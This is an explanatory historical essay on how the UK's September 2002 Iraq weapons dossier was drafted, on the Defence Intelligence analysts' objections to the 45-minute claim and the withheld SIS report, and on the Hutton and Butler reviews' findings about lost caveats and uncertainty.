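# UK Defence Intelligence, the Iraq weapons dossier and the Butler Review's reforms of intelligence analysis

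## How the September 2002 dossier was written

On 24 September 2002 the British government published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a dossier on the chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes it believed Saddam Hussein was running. The dossier carried the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the Cabinet Office committee of agency heads and senior officials that approves the government's agreed intelligence assessments. *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that the JIC had never produced a public document, and that no government had openly drawn on its work to argue for international action. Britain joined the invasion of Iraq six months later, and the troops found no significant stocks of the weapons the dossier had described.

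### The bodies that handled the intelligence

A report from an Iraqi informant went through several stages before it reached a minister. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), or MI6, ran the human sources and issued their reports. The Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS), part of the Ministry of Defence, employed the specialists who could interpret them. The Assessments Staff, some 30 officials on loan to the Cabinet Office from other departments, drafted papers for the JIC, and experts from across government usually debated a draft before the committee saw it. The JIC met every week to settle the text and issued a single agreed view. Its assessments did not record dissents, as American ones could, but they could set out rival interpretations if all the members thought them viable.

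The Butler Review divides the evaluation of intelligence into validation, analysis and assessment. Validation checks the source. Reports from human sources usually arrive at second hand, sometimes at third or fourth, so the collecting agency has to find out whether each person in the chain quoted the last one correctly, whether the original informant had access to the facts, and whether anyone is lying for money or on orders. Analysis then works out what the report means, which takes people who know the subject. During the Second World War, Britain's main rocket expert insisted that an object on German test-stands could not be a rocket, because he knew only solid-fuel rockets. The object was the V-2, which burned liquid fuel. Assessment puts all the evidence together, secret and open, and judges what it implies. The danger at this stage is that assessors hold reports that contradict the existing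 picture to a higher standard than reports that fit it.

A report from an honest, well-placed and correctly quoted informant can still be of limited use if he did not say which weapon he meant.

### What the JIC said about its own evidence

In its secret papers of 2002 the JIC was fairly frank about how little intelligence it had. On 15 March it called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes "sporadic and patchy". On 21 August, in a paper on Saddam's options if the United States attacked, it admitted it knew "little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological weapons] work since late 1998", the year the United Nations inspectors left. On 9 September, in a paper on how Iraq might use such weapons, it warned that "intelligence remains limited" and that much of the paper was "necessarily based on judgement and assessment".

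These warnings appeared in the body of each paper, however, not among the key judgements on the front page. The first key judgement of 9 September stated without qualification that Iraq "has a chemical and biological weapons capability" and that Saddam was prepared to use it. Butler and his colleagues, who read the underlying material, traced the firmer judgements in that paper to four new reports from three sources. Most of the informants behind the first report assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons but did not know this directly. Another source passed on what he called "common knowledge" in his circle. The committee had used one human intelligence report for its August paper and otherwise relied on its own judgement.

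This was defensible because both papers were meant to help military planners, who needed to know the worst that troops might face, and a careful planner assumes that the weapons exist. In a public document, the same statement looks like a finding. The dossier repeated many of the judgements of 9 September but left out the warnings. The JIC had written that intelligence remained limited. The dossier said instead that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but "provides a fuller picture of Iraqi plans and capabilities", a change that Butler and his colleagues counted as a serious weakness.

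### From four countries to one

Most of the documents recording how the dossier was written became public through Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert caught up in a dispute between the BBC and the government over the dossier. The inquiry's report, Hutton (2004), *Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly*, reprints the drafts in its appendices, and its sixth chapter, *The issues which arise*, goes through them almost line by line.

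The dossier began in February 2002, when the Cabinet Office commissioned a paper, for possible publication, on the weapons of Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. In mid-March Downing Street and the Foreign Office narrowed it to Iraq. The Assessments Staff finished the paper, the JIC confirmed it, and on 21 March it reached the prime minister's office, where officials decided that the time was not right to publish it. The staff kept updating it, and by 20 June it had become a set of briefing papers that also covered the history of UN inspections and the regime's human rights record. On 16 July Downing Street put publication on hold.

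Tony Blair, the prime minister, reversed that on 3 September, when he told a press conference that the dossier would appear in the next few weeks. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the last and widest of the official investigations, quotes Michael Williams, an adviser to the foreign secretary, who wrote that day that the draft was "certainly not a 'killer' dossier" and that he was surprised not to see stronger material. John Williams, who was advising the Foreign Office on media strategy, also found no "killer fact" in it. He recommended a careful assessment that "avoids over-statement", aimed at readers who understood that intelligence is partial.

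On 5 September Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications and strategy, chaired a meeting about the structure of the dossier. He reported afterwards that there would be a "substantial rewrite", that the text had to contain "real intelligence material", and that John Scarlett, chairman of the JIC, and Julian Miller, chief of the Assessments Staff, would be in charge. Campbell wrote in his diary, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, that the dossier "had to be revelatory" and that Scarlett had warned that there was very little material on nuclear weapons.

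A second meeting, on 9 September, dealt with control of the text. Scarlett spoke to Campbell privately beforehand and asked for a written statement that he alone would have command of the exercise. Campbell largely gave him this in a memorandum that day. He wrote that the dossier had to be "the work of you and your team", and be seen as such, because its credibility depended on that, and that it should contain nothing that Scarlett and the agencies were not "100% happy with". Campbell would lead a separate group on presentation, and Scarlett could accept or reject its suggestions. Scarlett told Hutton that Campbell could properly chair both meetings because neither had discussed intelligence.

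The document's purpose is less clear. Scarlett said in evidence that it was in no sense "designed to make a case for anything", but the Iraq Inquiry concluded that it was designed to "make the case" for urgent action to disarm Iraq. In an email of 11 September, the Assessments Staff told the intelligence agencies that Downing Street, "through the Chairman", wanted the document "as strong as possible within the bounds of available intelligence". The email asked whether the agencies could name more suspicious scientists, give more detail on nuclear purchases, and say how many chemical and biological weapons of each type Iraq had. The sender admitted that everyone had been over some of this before, and wanted answers by noon the next day. The restriction to available intelligence was genuine, and Blair stressed it when he gave evidence. But the email did not ask for anything that might weaken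 the text, and a search on those terms tends to produce claims close to the limit of what the intelligence can support.

### The 45-minute claim

The dossier's best-known claim, about how quickly Iraq could ready chemical and biological munitions, was based on a report that SIS received on 29 August and sent to the Assessments Staff the next day. This was too late for the paper that the JIC discussed on 4 September. The claim therefore appears in every version of the dossier from 5 September but not in the draft of 20 June. The report came from a single source, whom SIS considered established and reliable, quoting a senior Iraqi officer. It gave a time for getting the munitions ready but did not identify them or specify where they would be moved from or to.

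| September 2002 | Document | Summary | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Draft JIC assessment | (no extract) | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions from "forward-deployed storage sites" could be "ready for firing within 45 minutes" |
| 9 | JIC assessment | (no extract) | Intelligence "indicates" that munitions could be "ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" |
| 10/11 | Draft dossier | Recent intelligence "indicates" that Iraq "could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes" | Intelligence "has suggested" that the military "would be able to use" them within 45 minutes |
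| 16 | Draft dossier | Some weapons "could be ready within 45 minutes" | The military "may be able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |
| 19 | Draft dossier | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes" | The military "are able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |
| 20 | Draft dossier | Some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes" | The military "are able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |

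The first change in the table was meant to make the claim more accurate. A DIS branch pointed out on 6 September that 45 minutes was the maximum in the report and that the average was 20. The drafters also removed the forward storage sites because the report did not mention them, although Scarlett told Hutton that his staff still believed the officer had meant such sites. They also took the munitions to be mortar shells or other small-calibre battlefield weapons, "quite different from missiles". The dossier omitted this interpretation, so members of the public who read about weapons of mass destruction and 45 minutes could not tell that the officials responsible had mortar shells in mind.

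The draft of 16 September also presented the claim as a conclusion of the JIC itself, listing it among the things that the intelligence "allows us to judge". The summary of the previous draft had reported what recent intelligence indicated. By 19 September the wording in the main text had changed from "may be able to deploy" to "are able to deploy".

### Campbell's minute and Scarlett's reply

Between those two drafts, on 17 September, Campbell sent Scarlett a minute with some comments from Blair and sixteen points of his own. Scarlett replied the next day and agreed to most of them. He strengthened the language on Iraq's concealment plans, emphasised in the summary that Saddam had made progress despite sanctions, and replaced a "could" with "capable of being used". He deleted a sentence about the "probable" renovation of a vaccine plant, a cut that DIS analysts had also suggested. He added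 the figure of 60,000 aluminium tubes to the summary, but removed it on 19 September after what he called "very recent exchanges on intelligence channels".

Scarlett also refused several requests. Campbell asked whether the dossier could say that Saddam had "secured" uranium from Africa, and Scarlett answered that the agreed reading of the intelligence allowed only "sought". He did not add a list of quantities of shells and sprays, because there was no intelligence to support it. He also kept a "might" that Campbell thought "reads very weakly". When Blair wanted the chapter on current programmes in a different order, Scarlett replied that the new version had less impact. This was an odd reason for the chairman of the JIC to give, because it concerned presentation.

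The nuclear passages caused the most trouble. In a message collected in the Ministry of Defence's *Iraq Dossier* (2002), John Williams complained on 17 September that journalists would read them and conclude that sanctions were working perfectly well. The following morning an official told colleagues that, after comments from Downing Street, the drafters were adding two text boxes, one on Iraq's lack of a civil nuclear programme and one on timelines. In the second box, the drafters still conceded that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

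Two of Campbell's points were about places where the summary was firmer than the main text. The summary said that one of Saddam's sons had authority over chemical and biological weapons, while the text said only that he "may have". Scarlett said that the intelligence supported only "may have", and the summary was weakened to match the text. The summary also said that weapons "could be ready" in 45 minutes, while the text said "may be able to deploy". In this case the text was strengthened instead, and became firmer than the summary's "could". Scarlett said in his reply only that the language "has been tightened".

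Scarlett gave Hutton two explanations for this. The first was that the Assessments Staff had noticed the inconsistency and discussed it at nine o'clock on the morning of 17 September, before Campbell's minute arrived. DIS had by then objected that the summary was too strong, and the staff had answered that a judgement is either there or not, and cannot be softened with "intelligence suggests". The second explanation, which Scarlett gave when the BBC's counsel cross-examined him, was that the drafters had gone back to the original report and found no "may" in it.

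The first explanation is a good answer to the charge that Campbell dictated the change. The second is weaker, because an informant's report shows how certain the informant sounded, and analysts must judge whether that certainty is justified. The BBC's counsel made much the same point, noting that the JIC had considered the report on 9 September and chosen the word "indicates". Scarlett replied that the word had described only that one report, and that the later judgement also rested on wider knowledge of Iraq's forces. The phrase "intelligence indicates" survived in one paragraph of the main text, but not in the list of main conclusions at the head of the same chapter or in the summary, where most people would look.

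Scarlett had asked JIC members for essential comments by three o'clock on 19 September. At 3.45 Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, wrote in an email that there was "a bit of a problem" with the statement that Saddam would use chemical and biological weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Powell said it supported the argument that there was no threat unless the West attacked. Scarlett removed the condition. He told Hutton that the email had prompted him to look again, but that the decision was a professional one, because other recent reports linked the weapons to Saddam's regional ambitions. The JIC did not meet again before publication, but its members received the final draft on 20 September and could object.

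Hutton was satisfied that Scarlett had accepted nothing from Downing Street that the intelligence did not support, and the Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text. The refusals support these findings, but they also show the limits of the protection. Scarlett was checking whether some intelligence could support each phrase, and a text can pass that check throughout while gradually leading readers to think the evidence is better than it is.

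### The foreword

Campbell drafted the foreword that appeared over Blair's name and enclosed it with the minute of 17 September. In that version, Blair believed the sources had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons. By 20 September, the sentence referred to "the assessed intelligence" instead of the sources. This was a larger claim because it attributed the certainty to the JIC, which had called the intelligence limited eleven days earlier. The Iraq Inquiry found that the assessed intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the JIC should have made that clear to Blair.

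The first draft also said that Blair was not arguing that Saddam had the means to strike London or anywhere else in Britain with a nuclear weapon, and added in brackets that "he could not". The published dossier does not include that sentence, but its foreword kept the line about weapons ready within 45 minutes.

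## The Defence Intelligence analysts' objections, 2002 to 2004

Brian Jones, a metallurgist by training, ran the DIS branch that analysed intelligence on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had worked for the DIS since 1987 and had led the branch since it was formed in about 1996. He was on leave from 30 August to 18 September 2002, almost the whole period in which the Assessments Staff wrote the dossier. When he came back, his staff told him that they had been commenting on draft after draft at very short notice, and some of them were unhappy with the result. His chemical weapons analyst, whom the inquiries did not name, thought that parts of the text misrepresented his assessment of the intelligence. But David Kelly, who often advised the branch and was in the office that day reading the latest draft, told Jones that he thought it was good.

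### Three papers in four days

The first written objection to the 45-minute judgement went to the Assessments Staff on 17 September, while Jones was still away. One of his staff called the wording in the summary "rather strong since it is based on a single source" and proposed "intelligence suggests" instead. The DIS comments also questioned whether the intelligence its analysts had seen could support some of the statements on chemical and biological weapons. Julian Miller's drafting group discussed the comments that morning but kept no minutes. According to the Iraq Inquiry, an SIS officer at the meeting told the DIS representatives that very sensitive new intelligence supported the statements on production, and that very few people would be allowed to read it. That afternoon Tony Cragg, the deputy chief of defence intelligence, heard an account of the meeting and did not take the matter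 further.

Jones wrote his own minute on 19 September to his line manager, Paul Roper, the DIS director of science and technology, and copied it to Cragg's office. He explained that his branch had not seen some of the new intelligence and so could not confirm several statements in the draft. He had "a number of questions" about the 45-minute claim. He also thought the evidence was weak for a claim that Iraq had used mustard gas against the Shia uprising of 1991. The minute is mild in tone, and Jones later told Butler and his colleagues that he had been guarded because it carried a low security classification.

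The chemical weapons analyst was blunter. On 20 September he sent Roper a memo that went through the dossier passage by passage.

| Passage in the draft | The analyst's objection |
|---|---|
| Foreword: the intelligence "has established beyond doubt" that Saddam continued to produce chemical and biological weapons | The intelligence available to him "has NOT established beyond doubt" that he had |
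| Foreword: military planning allows for some weapons to be ready within 45 minutes | A single source, reported as fact; say "intelligence suggests" |
| Summary: Iraq has "continued to produce chemical and biological agents" | Say "probably continued" |
| Summary: some weapons "are deployable within 45 minutes" | Unclear in meaning, and "too strong" for the intelligence behind it |
| Main text: intelligence "shows" that Saddam attaches great importance to these weapons | "Far too strong"; "indicates" would be "more balanced" |

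The JIC had already held its last meeting on the dossier, on 18 September. Cragg attended in place of his chief, a day after hearing his staff's objections. He did not recall any discussion of the 45-minute wording. The government published the claims about production and the 45 minutes without the changes the analysts wanted.

### "Shows" and "indicates"

Much of the argument was about the difference between writing that intelligence "shows" something, which treats it as established, and writing that it "indicates" something, which means that the evidence points that way but could still mislead. Jones applied this distinction to one statement after another in his minute. For example, the intelligence he had seen indicated that Iraq was planning to hide its weapons programmes, but did not show it. In evidence reprinted in *The issues which arise*, he told Hutton that he found even "indicates"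 a little strong for the 45-minute claim. He could accept it in the main text, but he thought the summary and the foreword went too far.

Changing the verb might have done little to convey the uncertainty to the public, who would have been much more likely to notice the analyst's "probably". Butler and colleagues, writing about ministers, observed that an "untutored or busy reader" could miss the difference between "indicates" and "shows".

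Jones had three doubts about the 45-minute report itself. The first was that it was second-hand. SIS regarded its source as reliable, but he was passing on what someone else had told him, and Jones could not recall knowing much about that person at the time.

His second doubt was that the report did not distinguish chemical from biological weapons. Biological agents that can kill on a large scale are living organisms that take an appreciable time to affect their victims, so a commander would seldom care whether he could fire them in 45 minutes or several hours. The analysts therefore leaned towards thinking that the officer had meant chemical weapons. But chemical agents also differ from one another, and the branch would normally have wanted to know which one he meant before relying on the report.

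The third doubt was the lack of supporting evidence. Some reports on Iraqi plans and logistics fitted the claim. But the analysts looked for signs that Iraq was making chemical agent, filling weapons with it or testing the weapons, and found no good evidence of any of these. This was the most serious of the three doubts, because the 45-minute claim depended on Iraq having chemical weapons.

### What the analysts accepted

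Jones told Hutton that his branch had "at no stage argued" for removing the 45-minute claim and that he considered the intelligence important. In his minute, he wrote that Iraq had "probably" continued to produce chemical agent. He was more confident about biological agent because of reports of mobile production plants, but he would not say that he knew. Roper recalled asking him on 23 September whether he was saying that Iraq had no such weapons. Jones replied that on balance he believed it had them, but with less conviction than the draft implied.

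The chemical weapons analyst may have been more sceptical. Roper told the Iraq Inquiry that the analyst could not rule out a few hundred tonnes of old stock, but had seen no evidence of new production since the 1991 Gulf War. But Roper was writing in 2011, and the analyst's own memo, which is a better guide to what he thought that week, mentions intelligence suggesting that production had continued.

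On at least one occasion, the DIS was less cautious than the JIC. In August 2002 it assessed that plague was "probably available" to Iraq as a weapon, while the JIC said "possibly". Butler and his colleagues saw no intelligence to support the stronger judgement.

The analysts' version of the dossier would therefore still have said, wrongly, that Iraq probably had these weapons. But the public would have known that the government's own specialists thought they might be mistaken.

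### The report of 11 September

The sensitive intelligence that the SIS officer mentioned on 17 September was a report SIS had issued six days earlier. SIS marked it "high impact" and described its origin as "a new source on trial with direct access", which meant that SIS had not yet established whether he was reliable. SIS dealt with an intermediary rather than the person who was supposed to have the access, and the report did not make this clear.

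According to the report, the regime had demanded faster production of chemical and biological agents, had built new plants across Iraq and had senior workers on a seven-day week. The source also claimed, in a detail that fits badly with the dossier, that about two weeks earlier all the factories involved had been ordered to stop production and decontaminate their machinery to prepare for the return of UN inspectors. SIS put the suspension in the report's title. Yet Butler and his colleagues found that the report had given the drafters "significant assurance" that "active, current production" was taking place. A specialist reading the report critically might have asked about this discrepancy.

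Richard Dearlove, the chief of SIS, personally approved the list of readers. It included Scarlett, Miller, Blair's foreign affairs adviser David Manning, and the private secretaries of the foreign and defence secretaries. It did not include Cragg, Air Marshal Joseph French (the chief of defence intelligence) or anyone in Jones's branch. According to notes of a telephone call on 11 September, Dearlove told Scarlett that SIS was on the edge of a breakthrough and that he expected more material within three or four weeks, including a "CD with everything in it". He wanted the report kept out of the dossier: "The moment we publish Saddam will lock up his BCW scientists."

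Dearlove briefed Blair the next day, and later said he had stressed that the source was unproven. Campbell, who was also there, wrote in his diary that Dearlove "said we could use some of the material through assertion". Scarlett and Miller did roughly that. They did not quote the report in the dossier, but they relied on it for the judgement that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents.

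The report also settled the argument with the DIS, although no DIS expert had read it. Jones learned that additional intelligence would have removed his staff's concerns if they had been able to see it. Roper had not seen it either. An SIS officer had told him about it in a short telephone call, and he understood that French and Cragg had both read it. Cragg had not, and he told the Iraq Inquiry that he had known nothing of its contents or its source. French confirmed that he had seen it, but he had not been briefed on it and assumed that his experts had at least been given the background.

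The report also left some of the objections unanswered because it was about production. Jones could not have learned from it who had supplied the 45-minute figure or which weapons that person had meant.

### The managers' answers

Cragg was "quite surprised" by Jones's minute because he thought the meetings of 17 September had dealt with the problem. It reached him late on 19 September, after Jones had gone home, and he was on leave from the next day. He decided that the 45-minute claim and the statements on production had already been through the Cabinet Office, and that years of earlier intelligence supported the rest. He did not take the matter to Scarlett because, he said, Scarlett would only have asked what he and French thought. He later added that he had read the minute as confirming that the dossier was "probably right" about production. This was a fair summary of Jones's belief,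 but it missed his complaint that the draft had turned a probability into a fact.

French saw the minute on 20 September and approved the dossier. He regarded differences of emphasis among specialists as normal, and from a military point of view he found it quite believable that some forces could fire such weapons within 45 minutes. A senior officer could reasonably judge this from his knowledge of armies, but it was not evidence that Iraq's army had the weapons.

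Scarlett told Hutton that the 45-minute report fitted what the JIC already believed about Iraq's command arrangements and its experience with chemical weapons, and added only a precise time. This was weaker support than it sounds, because the existing belief rested on little recent intelligence. Scarlett understood that SIS had arranged to brief DIS management in response to the DIS's objections about production, and when he heard no more he assumed the DIS agreed. Jones had in fact objected in writing, but his superiors had not passed the objection on.

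Dearlove went further than the others. Hutton's counsel read him a complaint from the memo of 20 September that the dossier reported the 45-minute claim as fact although it came from a single source. Dearlove said he was "rather bemused". "It rather implies that a single source cannot report a fact," he said, adding that nearly all SIS reports came from single sources and many had proved correct.

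Dearlove had a point, and Butler and colleagues partly accepted it, writing that it is wrong to treat single-source intelligence as always suspect. One photograph of missiles on their launchers outweighs any number of informants who say the division has none. In the Second World War the Allies rerouted Atlantic convoys on the strength of one intercepted message. But a photograph and an intercepted order are direct evidence of what an enemy has or intends, whereas the 45-minute report was one man's account of another man's remark. Two of Jones's doubts, about hearsay and vagueness, would have applied however many sources SIS had. The analysts had a good case, but their shorthand, "single source", was the weakest way to put it, and Dearlove could easily answer it.

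In June 2004 SIS told the Foreign Office that it had finally met the person behind the 45-minute report, and that the meeting had cast doubt on his reliability. Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, commented that the news appeared to "drive a coach and horses" through the 45-minute claim. SIS eventually withdrew that reporting too.

### A withdrawal that few people heard about

A year before that, in June 2003, SIS had met the man who was supposed to have supplied the contents of the 11 September report. He had worked on Iraq's chemical weapons before 1991, but he denied having provided any of the information, and SIS concluded that its source had invented it from the start. On 3 July an SIS officer wrote that the service had to withdraw the report and two related ones without causing "wide-spread scepticism about our CW reporting".

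SIS issued the formal withdrawal on 29 July, sending it to the offices of Straw and the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, but not to Downing Street. The next day Dearlove sent Blair the service's annual report with a covering letter saying he was "confident" that the pre-war intelligence picture would prove correct. Neither the report nor the letter mentioned any doubts about the reporting on Iraq's weapons. Straw said he learned of the withdrawal in September 2003, and Blair and Hoon said they learned of it only through the Butler Review in 2004.

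The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that oversees the agencies, was already examining the intelligence. Dearlove had told it on 17 July that the intelligence report came from a new source on trial and that SIS had since withdrawn it. The committee's findings, published in September 2003, said that the dossier should have made clear that the 45-minute claim referred to battlefield weapons. They also discussed the concerns of two DIS staff about chemical and biological production. The committee wrote that it had seen the secret intelligence and could "understand the basis" on which French and the JIC had taken their view. As the Iraq Inquiry later pointed out, the committee did not mention that SIS had withdrawn that intelligence. Anyone reading the findings would have concluded that better evidence outweighed the analysts' objections.

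### Jones before Hutton

The dispute became public because of David Kelly. In May 2003 the BBC journalist Andrew Gilligan, quoting an unnamed official, reported that the government had probably known the 45-minute figure was wrong before publishing it. Kelly was named as Gilligan's source and was found dead on 18 July. Hutton began his inquiry in August.

Jones, who had retired early that year, gave evidence on 3 September. He supported the BBC's report that Defence Intelligence experts had been unhappy with the claim, and said they had put their objections in writing. But he contradicted another part of the story, saying the experts had called the claim too strong, not false. He did not say that Downing Street had inserted it against their wishes.

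Nobody told Hutton about the withdrawal. In July 2004 Blair's spokesman said that SIS had still been checking the reports when Scarlett gave evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a formal notice dated 29 July. The spokesman also said that Hutton had been investigating the 45-minute claim, not the wider intelligence. This was more convincing, but the managers had used the withheld report in their evidence to explain why they had not acted on Jones's complaints about production.

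Hutton reported on 28 January 2004. He found that senior intelligence officials had considered Jones's concerns and had not acted on them, and that the JIC had approved the wording. He noted that Jones's branch had wanted the claim softened, not removed. These findings are accurate, but Hutton did not ask whether the officials had the information they needed to judge the concerns. Most of those who overruled the analysts on production had not read the report they were relying on.

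Lord Hutton's one concession to the critics was that he could not completely rule out that Blair's wish for a strong dossier had "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and the rest of the JIC to make it "somewhat stronger" than a normal assessment. He did not say how anyone could have detected such an influence. He was still satisfied that they had tried to keep the dossier consistent with the intelligence.

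### Butler's verdict on the dissent

Jones replied in the press a week later. The Independent's *Intelligence chief's bombshell* reported his view that the DIS's expert analysts had been "overruled" and that the dossier was misleading about Iraq's capabilities. He wrote that he had made his complaint formal so that his staff would not become scapegoats if nobody found large stocks of weapons. His managers had stopped the complaint from reaching the chairman of the JIC. The government had just rejected the parliamentary committee's proposal that such written dissents should go straight to the chairman, because it wanted to preserve the authority of line managers.

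The Butler Review, which Blair had set up the day before the article appeared, largely agreed with Jones when it reported that July. It concluded that he had been right to raise concerns about the certainty of the language on chemical weapons and about the 45-minute claim, given how vague the intelligence behind that claim was. It accepted that senior officials may sometimes take a broader view than their specialists on points of detail, but did not think this was such a case. The review understood why SIS wanted to protect a new source, but found no "insuperable obstacle" to showing the report to DIS experts. Withholding it had made the dossier's assessment of chemical production stronger than the intelligence justified. It had also deprived SIS of advice from the people best placed to tell it that its source might be unreliable.

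### The charge of deception

Jones (2006) later argued in *What they didn't tell us about WMD* that officials had welcomed the withheld report, which he called Report X, as a way to get an exaggerated dossier past the experts. He believed that some members of the JIC had read the report and understood that it contained little.

The timing supports Jones, because the report appeared just as the drafters needed firmer evidence, and within a week SIS was using it to answer the DIS. An unnamed SIS officer told the Iraq Inquiry that confidence in the source had rested partly on "wishful thinking" and that the service had "marketed" the intelligence before fully validating it. Jones also wrote that experts who eventually saw the report had rejected it within hours as "crap". SIS sent a reissued version to the DIS in April 2003, so experts there could have read it. But Jones gave no names and was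 repeating what others had told him, and second-hand sourcing was the first fault he had found with the 45-minute report.

The evidence about what officials believed at the time suggests that they did not intend to deceive. In a private call on 11 September, Dearlove sounded as if he thought he had found a remarkable source, and he wanted to keep the material out of the dossier. Wishful thinking is a serious failing in an intelligence service, but deceiving people requires knowing that what you tell them is false. Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion, and Jones produced no document or witness to show that anyone on the JIC had privately thought the report worthless.

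Jones was more convincing when he corrected the Butler Review's finding that the JIC had no reason to know that the experts had not examined the report. He replied that several JIC members did know, including the chairman, Scarlett. Scarlett later told the Iraq Inquiry that he had been aware of the DIS's complaint, that he and Miller had agreed that the DIS would have to see the report, and that as far as he was concerned "that happened". It had not, and he could have found this out by telephoning Jones's office.

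## The Butler Review's findings on uncertainty and the reforms of 2005

The Butler Review examined whether the intelligence in the dossier was reliable. Lord Hutton had ruled that question outside his terms of reference, calling it a "separate issue", as the Iraq Inquiry later recorded. The review's five members were all privy counsellors, senior figures trusted with secret papers. Lord Butler had been Cabinet Secretary, Lord Inge had been chief of the defence staff, and John Chilcot was a retired senior civil servant. The MPs Ann Taylor and Michael Mates sat on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which had already reported on the same intelligence. Between February and July 2004 the five met 36 times, heard 47 witnesses and visited Washington and Baghdad.

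Butler's team began with the JIC's assessments and asked the agencies for all the intelligence behind them, including reports that had been available but rejected. They compared the two to see whether the JIC had evaluated its evidence properly. They then read the policy papers to find out how ministers and officials had used the assessments. They also checked the intelligence and the assessments against facts that had since come to light. According to an essay published by the British Academy, Hutton had worked like a judge, testing charges, while Butler's team had worked more like contemporary historians. The historians' method was better suited to finding lost caveats, because a caveat can disappear without any misconduct.

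### What investigators found in Iraq

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led body that took over the search for weapons in June 2003, briefed the review's members on its progress but had not published its full report when the review ended. It had found a small number of chemical weapons made before 1991. It also had evidence that Iraq was developing missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed, but nothing to confirm that Iraq had made new chemical or biological warheads for them.

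The Butler Review concluded that the Iraqi regime had intended to resume its banned programmes once sanctions weakened, and was meanwhile carrying on illicit research and procurement. It also concluded that the regime did not have "significant - if any - stocks" of chemical or biological weapons fit for use, or developed plans for using them. Its members thought it would be rash to say that none would ever be found. They had heard that all the agent unaccounted for when the UN inspectors left in 1998 would fit into one petrol tanker. The dossier had therefore been roughly right about Saddam's ambitions and missiles, but wrong about the most important subject, his chemical and biological weapons.

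The review also examined how reliable SIS's sources had proved. SIS had five main sources on chemical and biological weapons, and two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002. One of these two could only repeat what he heard in his circle about weapons stocks. The other had passed on the claims of a new informant whom SIS now seriously doubted. SIS had withdrawn all of a third source's reports. It still trusted the remaining two, whose reports had been less alarming than the rest.

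A foreign intelligence service had supplied most of the reports that Iraq was making biological agent in mobile laboratories. SIS could not question the service's source directly until after the war. It then learned that the laboratories, as he described them, would have produced a slurry that did not keep well enough to stockpile. This removed the main reason for believing that Iraq had fresh stocks of biological agent.

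Officials had a chance to notice problems with the intelligence before the invasion. Britain gave the UN inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. The inspectors examined nine of the sites, at least in part, and found relevant material at two of them, missile engines at one and old nuclear documents at the other. Butler and his colleagues were surprised that nobody had formally re-evaluated the intelligence as these results came in. Officials presumed that the intelligence was right and blamed the lack of discoveries on Iraqi concealment and weak inspections.

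### How the warnings disappeared

The review took the exceptional step of printing long extracts from three JIC papers of 2002 beside the matching passages of the dossier. In general the dossier reflected the JIC's judgements fairly, but its drafters left out most of the conditions and warnings attached to them, as two of the comparisons show.

| Subject | JIC assessment | Dossier |
|---|---|---|
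| Chemical weapons | 9 September 2002: "following a decision to do so", Iraq could make mustard gas within weeks and the nerve agents sarin and VX within months, though it might already have made VX. Sarin and VX production would be "heavily dependent on hidden stocks of precursors" | Iraq has "the capability to produce" mustard gas, sarin, VX and two other nerve agents |
| Nuclear weapons | 15 March 2002: "there is very little intelligence", but the JIC continues to judge that Iraq is pursuing a nuclear weapons programme | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |

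The JIC's judgement on chemical weapons depended on Iraq first deciding to start production. To make nerve agents, Iraq would also need precursors, the chemicals from which they are made, and the JIC did not know how much of these Iraq had hidden. Readers of the dossier could not have worked this out from the word "capability". Under the definition the review adopted, a country with a capability has the knowledge, production facilities and raw materials, and the JIC was unsure about the raw materials.

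In the nuclear example, the judgement barely changed in the public summary, but the JIC paper stated in the same sentence how little evidence there was for it, and the summary carelessly left this out. Butler and his colleagues thought the JIC's nuclear assessments were its best work on Iraq, "thorough, balanced and measured", and more rigorous than those on chemical and biological weapons.

In another case the drafters kept a caveat but left out a fact that supported it. The dossier said that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes of a kind used in centrifuges for enriching uranium, but that there was "no definitive intelligence" that they were for a nuclear programme. Since the summer of 2001, intelligence reports had mentioned another possible use, as casings for rocket motors. The dossier did not say that Iraq would have had to shorten the tubes and machine metal off them inside and out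 to use them in centrifuges. The review found that this omission "materially strengthened the impression" that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges.

Some of the doubts missing from the dossier were already missing from the JIC paper of 9 September. One of the reports behind that paper suggested that most of Iraq's leaders were not convinced they would be able to use chemical and biological weapons. The JIC did not mention this, even to dismiss it. Blair left out more doubts when he later told the House of Commons that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

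The Butler Review said that the dossier's judgements went "to (although not beyond) the outer limits of the intelligence available". The dossier's introductory chapter on intelligence explained that the need to protect sources limited what the government could publish. Readers could easily have inferred that the government had firmer evidence than it published, but the most important information it withheld was how little it knew.

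### The 45-minute claim and the worst case

The review concluded that the JIC should not have used the 45-minute report, in its own assessment or in the dossier, without stating what the report was believed to refer to. If it referred to battlefield munitions, the timing was unremarkable, because a well-organised army unit might hope to be quicker. The report interested specialists because it seemed to confirm that Iraq had such munitions near its troops and arrangements for firing them. One witness gave the review a more accurate wording: a source "has claimed some weapons may be deployable within 45 minutes", but the type of weapon, the agent and the circumstances were unclear.

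The claim was so vivid that people later suspected officials of including it to attract attention. The review wrote to some 60 editors, and none of those who replied said the government had steered them towards particular passages before publication. Some said the claim had stood out because much of the dossier was old or technical. Most early readers found the document cautious, even dull, and it attracted more attention after the war than before it. This counts in the drafters' favour, although a cautious tone can also make readers more willing to believe the few dramatic claims.

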